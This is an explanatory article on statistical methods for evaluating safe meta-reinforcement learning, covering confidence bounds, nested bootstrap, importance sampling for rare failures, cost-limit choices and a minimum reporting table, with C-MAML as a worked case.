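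Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly studied the uncertainty from seeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most papers on this benchmark then used three or five runs, but they found that reliable median scores needed roughly 50 to 100. Tomilin and colleagues later ran 20 seeds on each of their eight safe reinforcement learning tasks. On average, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

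Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, because it is less noisy than the median and less sensitive to outliers than the mean. It is a poor choice for safety because it can hide the worst results. In the ten-room example, it would discard the room with a cost of 35 and give a reassuring 6. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that removing the few agents that learned to jump off a cliff immediately in every episode would ignore the algorithm's shortcomings.

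### When the test finds no violations

Suppose the robot adapts once in each of n rooms and never exceeds its limit. If a share p of all rooms would lead to a violation, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true share were above the bound, a result with no violations would occur less than 5% of the time.

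| Clean tasks | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A robot that violates its limit in a quarter of all rooms could therefore get through ten rooms without a violation. A claim that it violates the limit in fewer than 1% of rooms requires about 300 rooms without a violation.

Here n is the number of tasks. With thirty rooms and eight episodes in each, setting n to 240, the total number of episodes, would give a misleading bound of 1.2%.

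The same formula applies to seeds. If three meta-trained agents all turn out safe, the share of seeds that produce an unsafe agent could still be as high as 63%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports a similar interval, from 0 to 7.1%, for the probability that a new seed will reach a certain phase of the task when none of 50 seeds did. The formula above gives an upper limit of 5.8% because it puts the entire 5% chance of error on the upper side, while a two-sided interval divides it between both sides.

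A common textbook interval, the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors, fails when there are no violations, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested this interval in simulations based on AI agents that operate phone apps. With three attempts per setting, the nominal 95% interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time. The Wilson interval, which has a positive width even when the observed share is 0% or 100%, contained it close to 95% of the time.

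### A bound for new tasks

The calculation above bounds the chance of a violation in one new adaptation run in one new room. Sometimes the experimenter wants to know how many rooms the robot would be reliable in over many runs. One clean run per room isn't enough to tell, because a room with a 20% chance of a violation per run will show no violation in 80% of single runs.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of uncertainty in one bound. The method runs the policy many times on each sampled task and calculates a lower confidence bound on its performance. It then counts the tasks whose bound is below a required level. It uses this count, the total number of sampled tasks and the chance that each task's bound is wrong to calculate an upper bound on the share of new tasks where the policy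 would perform below that level.

For example, suppose an experimenter requires at least a 95% chance of a clean adaptation run in each room and allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of error for each room's bound. A room then passes after 225 clean runs in a row. If all 30 rooms pass, after 6,750 runs in total, the theorem supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that at most about 20% of new rooms do not meet the 95% requirement. The 20% bound is about twice the 9.5% from the simpler calculation, but it applies to repeated use.

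Schnitzer and colleagues checked their bounds against 10 million simulated runs in each of four environments, and the bounds held in every case. The bounds require tasks sampled independently from the distribution that the agent will meet in use, and the researchers leave distribution shift to future work. An earlier method, *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), lets the user exclude the worst sampled environments to certify a higher level of performance, but this raises the bound on the share of environments that fall below that level.

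*PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) gives an example in which its bound on average cost still holds after the task distribution shifts, provided the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the original is at most 0.0819. If rooms differed only in whether they were crowded, the share of crowded rooms could rise from 10% to about 24% within that limit.

### The largest observed cost

The maximum over test tasks can be too low if the test set contains no unsafe task. If 5% of tasks are unsafe, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten test tasks include none of them, and a 21% chance that 30 test tasks include none. Patterson and colleagues found the same problem with seeds. About 5% of one algorithm's training runs ended very badly, so there was about a 60% chance that ten runs would include no such failure.

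The maximum cost measured in testing does limit how likely a new task is to have a higher cost. If the robot runs once in each of 30 test rooms and once in a new room, each of the 31 rooms is equally likely to have the highest cost. The probability that the new room's cost exceeds the test maximum is therefore at most 1/31, or 3.2%. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for making predictions with a known error rate, uses this symmetry.

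However, 3.2% is an average over all the test sets the experimenter might have drawn. A bound that holds for at least 95% of test sets is the 9.5% from the table above, applied here to the chance that a new room's cost exceeds the observed maximum instead of the limit. Neither figure limits how far above the maximum a new room's cost could be.

Noise can also make the maximum too high. Suppose the robot's true expected cost is 8 in all 30 rooms, and the experimenter estimates each with a standard error of 1. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of the 30 estimates will average about 10. With a limit of 10, the experimenter has a 50% chance of reporting a breach in at least one room, even though the robot is well within its limit in all of them.

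This problem is worse with few episodes per task. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, estimates that ten episodes determine a success rate near 90% only to within 19 percentage points, and 100 episodes to within 6. If 30 tasks each had a true violation rate of 10% and were each tested for ten episodes, there would be an 89% chance that at least one task would show three or more violations.

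Experimenters can correct for this by choosing the worst tasks with one set of episodes and measuring them again with another. For example, they could pick the five rooms with the highest estimates and run new episodes only in those. If all rooms have a true cost of 8, the new estimates will average about 8, but if one room has a true cost of 35, its new estimate will again be about 35.

The reported result should be the average of the five new estimates, or each estimate with its own interval. Reporting the largest of the five would bring back some of the bias. That maximum would average 9.2 with the same standard error, or 8.6 with four times as many episodes. The second round can also leave out the worst room if the first round underestimated its cost.

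To re-measure cost during adaptation, the experimenter has to reset the agent and repeat the whole adaptation run. The correction applies only to estimates of expected cost. If the robot hit something 35 times in one test episode, that count doesn't change, even if the average for that room turns out to be lower.

Choosing the best result causes the opposite error. Agarwal and colleagues found that one Atari paper had reported the maximum over several evaluations for its new algorithm. When they scored an older algorithm the same way, its results were far above those in the paper. The equivalent mistake in a safety experiment would be to report the lowest cost from several evaluations.

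### A nested bootstrap

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. A nested bootstrap does this at each level of the experiment. For S agents, N test tasks and R adaptation runs of each agent on each task, it has these steps:

1. Draw S agents at random, with replacement.
2. Draw N tasks with replacement. If all agents met the same tasks, use the same draw for every agent.
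3. For each drawn agent and task, draw R adaptation runs with replacement. Keep the episodes of each run together, because later policies depend on earlier data.
4. Calculate the safety measure exactly as for the original data.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 about 10,000 times. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results form the 95% interval.

For the returned policy, step 3 should also resample the evaluation episodes within each run. Step 2 needs care because many experiments are not strictly nested. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) calls seeds and tasks crossed when every seed is run on the same tasks, and resamples the two independently. Drawing tasks separately for each agent would wrongly count one difficult room that all three agents encountered as three different rooms.

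In the ten-room example, the mean cost is 8.9, and resampling only the rooms gives a 95% interval from 6 to 14.7. The mean exceeds the limit of 10 in 26% of the resamples, so the experiment does not establish that the robot stays within its limit even on average.

D'Oro and colleagues tested in simulation the effect of leaving a level out of the bootstrap. When they resampled only repeated attempts, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 17% of the time. Coverage rose to 56% when they also resampled the configuration of the apps, and to 95% when they resampled the tasks as well. They did not resample the apps, because these were a fixed collection. Agarwal and colleagues likewise resampled runs but not Atari games. Keeping the games fixed is right for a claim about those games, but a claim about new rooms requires resampling the rooms.

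Resampling the bottom level, the runs within each task, is less important. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) resamples only tasks and keeps all attempts at each task together. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), also resampling within each group is more conservative. It can make the interval too wide because the differences between task averages already include some of the noise from individual runs, but this effect is small if each task has many runs.

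The bootstrap is unreliable with few seeds. With three, 1 in 27 resamples (3.7%) consists only of the seed with the lowest result, and the same share consists only of the seed with the highest. Both shares exceed the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval for the mean over seeds runs from the lowest result to the highest. It misses the true mean whenever all three results fall on the same side of it, which happens 25% of the time if each result is equally likely to fall above or below. The 95% interval therefore contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

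If the results are roughly normal, an alternative is the Student t interval, which multiplies the standard error by 4.3 for three seeds and by 2.3 for ten. With only three seeds, though, the experimenter can't check whether they are. Plotting each seed separately is less misleading than showing a narrow band. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* treats agreement between its three seeds as the main evidence and does not rely on the bootstrap interval.

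The bootstrap also handles rare events poorly, because it can only resample what the experiment observed. If all 30 test rooms are clean, every resample is clean too, and the interval for the share of unsafe rooms runs from 0 to 0. The bound of 9.5% is the right figure to report instead. The bootstrap is also unsuitable for the maximum, because no resample can exceed the largest observed value. In the ten-room example, the maximum is 35 in 65% of resamples and 6 in the rest.

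### Search for rare failures

Random testing takes many runs when failures are rare. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a four-legged robot failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 simulated runs. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

*Importance sampling* tests dangerous tasks more often than they occur and then corrects for this. If p(i) is the probability of task i in the task distribution, and q(i) is its probability in the test, the estimated share of tasks with a violation is

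$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{violation on task } i].$$

Suppose 2% of rooms have a narrow doorway, and the robot violates its limit in a fifth of these and in no others, so the true share of rooms with a violation is 0.4%. A random set of 300 rooms has a 30% chance of containing none. If the experimenter instead gives half of the 300 rooms a narrow doorway, about 30 will have a violation. Each gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, so the estimate is 30 × 0.04/300 = 0.4%. Random sampling would need about 8,300 rooms for the same precision.

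This works only if the experimenter correctly identifies where violations are likely. If one violation occurred in a room without a narrow doorway, its weight of 1.96 would raise the estimate from 0.4% to over 1%. If the test contained no such rooms, the estimate would miss their violations entirely. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates failure rates of language models, warns that the estimate can fail in this way even when the test produces many more failures than random sampling would.

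A partial safeguard is to draw a fixed fraction λ of the test tasks from the original distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) combines this with an automatic search that repeatedly shifts the test distribution towards the failures found so far. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also limits the weights with a mixture, and uses the samples to calculate both an estimate of the failure probability and a high-confidence bound on it.

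A second estimate based on different assumptions can reveal problems with a measurement. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes a language model's failures more common, measures how their rate changes, and extrapolates back to the original model. It compares the result with an importance-sampling estimate from the same data. The extrapolation depends on the trend staying regular, while importance sampling depends on the test producing every important kind of failure.

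For the wheeled robot, the experimenter could use a shift sweep to find dangerous kinds of room and then oversample them in a separate test. Computing the weights requires knowing the task distribution, which is known for a room generator but not for customers' homes. Without that distribution, the experimenter can still report a violation rate for each kind of room, but not an overall rate.

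## Compare methods and write the report

A comparison of methods has to show reward and cost together. A table that lists only costs would rank a parked robot that never reaches its goal above every robot that completes its task.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, compares eight safe algorithms with PPO, which ignores cost. It reports reward as a fraction of PPO's and cost as a fraction of the limit. On a task in which a four-legged robot walks to a series of goals, three of the safe algorithms had a cost of 0.00, but their rewards were only 0.05, 0.00 and 0.00. CPO had the highest reward of the eight, 0.30, and its cost was 0.50, half the limit, but ranking by cost alone would put it fourth.

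### Rank methods at the same limit

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposes a rule for comparing training runs. Any agent that breaches the limit ranks below every agent that meets it. Between two agents that meet the limit after equal amounts of interaction, the better one has a higher return or a lower cost rate over all of training, and is at least as good on the other measure. If each is ahead on one measure, the rule doesn't rank them.

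Later benchmarks mostly use a simpler version, in which the method with the highest reward among those within the limit wins. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its undiscounted episode cost, averaged over 128 evaluation episodes, is below 25. They count how often each algorithm is safe and how often it wins across 24 combinations of task and difficulty. PPOLag was safe in 96% of the combinations but won only 2. P3O, which raises its penalty on cost when the agent breaches the limit, won 8 but was safe in only 71%. How often an algorithm is safe matters more to someone who must deploy whatever policy it produces, while how often it wins matters more to someone who can test a policy and discard it.

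Both figures describe only the final policy. Tomilin and colleagues also measured the average positive excess during training, divided by the limit, for four of the algorithms at the easiest level. P3O had the largest violations in nearly every task where any of the four exceeded the limit. In one task, its average excess was larger than the limit, although its final policy was safe. This average falls as a run adds safe episodes, so it is comparable only between runs of equal length.

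In a meta-test, the safety requirement should cover the adaptation period. For example, an experimenter might require zero cumulative excess in at least 90% of tasks, then rank the methods that meet this requirement by the reward of their returned policies.

A sharp cut-off at the cost limit can make the ranking depend on noise. In one of the car tasks of Ji and colleagues, an algorithm with a reward of 0.82 and a cost of 1.09 times the limit ranks below one with a reward of 0.55 and a cost of 0.86 times the limit. That ranking is right if the first algorithm's true cost exceeds the limit. If the confidence interval for that cost includes the limit, the experimenter should call the comparison undecided.

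Dividing reward by cost does not solve this problem. Ji and colleagues report such a ratio in one table, using averages over ten tasks. A cautious robot with a reward of 0.1 and a cost of 0.1 would score 1, while one with a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 1, exactly at the limit, would score 0.9. The second robot would rank lower even though it also meets the limit and earns nine times as much reward.

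### Vary the limit

The choice of limit can decide which method wins. These invented results are for two methods that train and adapt under three different limits:

| Limit | Method A: cost | Method A: goal reached | Method B: cost | Method B: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 45% | 7.5 | 58% |
| 10 | 9.2 | 70% | 9.6 | 64% |
| 20 | 16 | 74% | 19 | 88% |

At a limit of 5, only A stays within the limit. At 10, A has both the lower cost and the higher success rate, but at 20, B has the higher success rate. An experiment run only at 20 would therefore favor B, even for readers who need a limit of 5. The experimenter should plot reward against the cost each method incurred, because a plot against the limit would not show that B exceeded the strictest limit by 2.5.

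*OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, trains two algorithms, CPO and CUP, under four limits on motor power, from 4.32 to 144. Both ended above the strictest limit. CPO earned less reward under the two stricter limits than under the two looser ones. CUP played least accurately under the loosest limit, though with three seeds per limit this may be chance. Tomilin and colleagues found that tightening PPOLag's limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward far more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

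A very strict limit can make all methods look the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a limit of 20 to six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and in two of them the returns of all four methods fell to near zero. The paper describes limits that scale with task difficulty as preferable. Scaled limits are sensible for telling algorithms apart, but if the limit comes from a real safety requirement, the experimenter should report near-zero returns as a finding instead of relaxing the limit.

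Testing several limits can require training several models. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model for all limits with its proposed method, but a separate model per limit for the baselines whose training depends on the limit. Meta-reinforcement learning methods differ in the same way. SCARED, the method of Moeini and colleagues, receives its remaining cost allowance as an input, so one meta-trained agent can produce the whole curve. A paper should state how many agents it trained for each curve.

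### How a generous limit flatters a method

Many papers report *normalised cost*, which is cost divided by the limit. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), known as DSRL, set the usual formula for agents that learn from recorded data:

$$C_{\text{normalised}}=\frac{C+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}.$$

Here C is the episode cost, κ is the limit, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. A value of at most 1 means the policy meets the limit. If the limit is zero, the result depends mainly on ε. For example, a cost of 1 gives 11 with ε = 0.1 and 101 with ε = 0.01.

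A looser cost limit lowers a policy's normalised cost without changing its behaviour. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both use limits of 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A policy with a cost of 18 would have normalised costs of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.23 under these limits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses a limit of 10, which would give the same policy a normalised cost of 1.8.

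Averaging over limits makes this worse. The 2024 study averages normalised cost over three limits and three seeds, and marks a method as safe if the result is below 1. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also combines three limits and three seeds in each result, then highlights the highest reward among the safe methods. An agent that ignored its limit and always had a cost of 34 would have normalised costs of 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43, which average 0.99. It would count as safe despite exceeding the strictest limit by 70%.

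Normalised cost also has the weaknesses of the cost it is calculated from. The 2026 study with the limit of 10 trains its agent with information about which individual states are safe, but warns that its results show only average episode cost, not whether the agent was safe at every step.

Ray and colleagues instead divide a method's positive excess by that of unconstrained PPO, which makes a violation look small on tasks where PPO's excess is large. In the results of Ji and colleagues, PPO's cost is 38.33 times the limit on one running task and 1.31 times the limit on one pushing task. A method with a cost of 1.5 times the limit would have a normalised violation of 0.5/37.33 = 0.013 on the first task and 0.5/0.31 = 1.6 on the second. A paper that uses either normalisation should report the raw cost and the limit next to the result.

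### Conditions for a fair comparison

All methods should have the same number of adaptation episodes of the same length. If a method needs more episodes, the paper can show its results at both the common budget and its own. Matching the number of updates instead doesn't work, because one update can take a single episode or twenty.

Methods should also start from the same policy, as the four in Ni and Kamgarpour's experiment do, or the paper should state the difference. Many methods aim to provide a better starting policy, so giving them all the same one would remove what the experiment is meant to test. For these methods, the experimenter can combine each starting policy with each adaptation rule. With two of each, four runs show whether an advantage comes from the starting policy, the adaptation rule or the combination.

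Tuning should be equal too, with the same number of configurations tried for each method on the validation tasks. Li and colleagues gave ISDAC and both baselines the same settings, which is simple and transparent, but settings that suit one method may handicap another.

The baselines should include at least one method designed for constraints, because beating an agent that ignores cost shows only that the constraint mechanism has some effect. Li and colleagues include PEARL-Lagrangian for this reason, and they explain why they left out three optimisation-based safe methods. The starting policy, run without any adaptation, is also a useful baseline. If it earns as much reward as the adapted policy at the same cost, adaptation has not helped on those tasks.

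Finally, the paper should report violations in meta-training and at meta-test separately, because a single total doesn't show whether the violations happened in a simulator or on real machines. Suppose meta-training causes 50,000 contacts and then prevents 100 contacts on each new task, compared with learning from scratch. If meta-training happens in a simulator, the robot is safer from the first real task, but if it happens on real machines, the method needs 500 tasks to prevent as many contacts as it caused.

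### C-MAML as a worked case

Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, carried out an early comparison that meets several of these conditions. Their method, C-MAML, looks for a starting policy π that becomes a good policy π_p after adapting to task p:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_p\big[J_p(\pi_p)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_p\big[J_c(\pi_p)\big]\le d,\quad \mathbb{E}_p\big[J_c(\pi)\big]\le d.$$

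J_p is the expected return on task p, J_c is the expected cost and d is the limit. The first constraint applies to the adapted policies and the second to the starting policy. Both average over tasks, so a safe task can offset an unsafe one.

C-MAML saves computation by ignoring how the adaptation step depends on the starting parameters. This discards information about safety, and the second constraint is meant to replace that information. A safety critic estimates the starting policy's future cost, which C-MAML penalises using an adjustable weight.

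In the main experiment, a simulated robot has to reach a goal among ten hazards and ten fragile vases, with a cost limit of 5. Daaboul and colleagues report both meta-training and adaptation on the same 106 layouts and describe no held-out ones, so the experiment tests adaptation to familiar tasks.

The experiments compare four starting policies: a random one, one pretrained with TRPO-Lagrangian (a standard algorithm that penalises cost), one from MAML without a constraint, and one from C-MAML. TRPO-Lagrangian then adapts all four for ten iterations, so differences between the curves come from the starting policies. None of the four comes from a competing safe meta-reinforcement learning method.

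C-MAML adapted faster than the random start and kept its mean cost close to the limit. The pretrained and MAML policies also adapted quickly, but at higher cost. Results were similar with CPO as the adaptation algorithm and a limit of 10. In an easier environment with fewer obstacles and a limit of 0.75, C-MAML's mean cost took ten steps to come down to the limit, so it was too high for most of the adaptation period.

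Daaboul and colleagues also tested C-MAML without the safety critic. Both versions sometimes exceeded the limit during adaptation, but the full version stayed within it more consistently. They show this with a histogram of tasks by mean cost, which shows high-cost tasks that an average would hide.

For two randomly chosen layouts, numbered 122 and 233, the paper prints the mean cost and return at every iteration for three of the starting policies. This makes it possible to calculate the excess over the limit of 5, here summed over the starting policy and the ten iterations that follow:

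| Layout and starting policy | Final cost | Final return | Iterations over the limit | Summed positive excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122, C-MAML | 4.3 | 2.7 | 5 of 11 | 2.9 |
| 122, pretrained | 8.3 | 2.4 | 5 of 11 | 21.8 |
| 122, random | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 of 11 | 23.5 |
| 233, C-MAML | 0.0 | 2.1 | 10 of 11 | 99.7 |
| 233, pretrained | 37.1 | 0.1 | 11 of 11 | 433.1 |
| 233, random | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1 of 11 | 7.2 |

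On layout 122, C-MAML has the highest final return and by far the smallest excess. On layout 233, it ends with the highest return and no cost, but it exceeded the limit in every earlier iteration, with a peak cost of 31.2, more than six times the limit. A comparison of final policies would miss these violations. The random start had less than a tenth of C-MAML's excess on this layout, but its return was negative in seven iterations and still poor at the end. Whether C-MAML's better final policy is worth the extra collisions depends on how harmful a collision is and how long the robot will use the policy.

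As with Xu and Zhu's adaptation steps, the sums understate the harm if each iteration contains several episodes.

### A minimum report

A safe meta-reinforcement learning paper should report the same information for every test task. The table below lists the minimum to report and fills it in for the ten-room example, in which one meta-trained agent adapts once to each room over eight episodes. The table adds a room split, a goal rate and a shift sweep to the example.

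| Item | Entry for the ten-room example |
|---|---|
| Definition of violation | An episode with more than 10 steps of contact, undiscounted |
| Episodes counted | All 8 episodes from the reset, 400 steps each, including exploration |
| Limit per task | 10 in every room |
| Task split | Training: 200 rooms with 3–6 obstacles; validation: 20 rooms with 7–8; test: 10 rooms with 9–12 |
| Reward | Goal reached in the last episode in 8 of 10 rooms |
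| Per-task costs | Nine rooms: 28, 22, 16, 12, 9, 8, 7, 6; tenth room: 35 in every episode |
| Mean final cost | 8.9 (95% interval: 6 to 14.7) |
| Rooms over the limit in the last episode | 1 of 10 (2% to 40%) |
| Rooms over the limit in any episode | 10 of 10 (72% to 100%) |
| Mean cumulative excess | 54.2 (38 to 86.6) |
| Worst room's cumulative excess | 200 |
| Tail mean of cumulative excess, worst fifth | 119 |
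| Shift sweep | Mean cumulative excess of 21 with 6 obstacles, 97 with 15 and 180 with 18 |
| Released logs | Cost and unsafe-state flag for all 32,000 steps, and the seeds of all rooms |

The intervals for means come from resampling the rooms, and the intervals for shares are Wilson intervals. With one agent, neither kind includes variation between seeds, and the paper should state this.

The full table shows that after eight episodes, the robot met its limit of 10 in nine of ten rooms, but it exceeded the limit in all ten while adapting, by a total of 54.2 contact steps per room on average. This result is short enough to include in an abstract, and it is more accurate than the claim that the robot keeps within its limit, which the experimenter could make from the mean final cost alone.

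### Is fuller reporting worth the effort?

Most of the table requires almost no resources. There is a strong case for publishing the log of 32,000 steps, which takes up only 160 kilobytes at five bytes per step. The printed figures for layout 233 show a long series of violations that would not be visible in the final policy or the average over 106 layouts.

Additional seeds, limits and sweep levels add a lot of computing time. Five seeds at each of four limits require 20 rounds of meta-training instead of one, unless the agent can take the limit as an input. Faster simulators reduce this time. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full evaluation takes two weeks on one graphics processor, compared with almost a year on Safety-Gymnasium. On a real robot, a shift sweep also causes some of the harm it measures. The experimenter can run the sweep in simulation and repeat a few of the milder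 levels on the robot, or leave it out and make no claim about unfamiliar tasks.

A longer report also gives authors more results to choose from, and they may put the most flattering one in the abstract. To prevent this, they should name one main safety measure and its pass mark before testing. The main text then needs only that measure, the reward and the result on the worst task, and the rest can go in an appendix.

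If there are resources for only some of the resource-intensive items, adding test tasks should usually come first. With ten test rooms, the share of rooms still over the limit after adaptation could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%, and testing at more limits or with more obstacles would not narrow that range.
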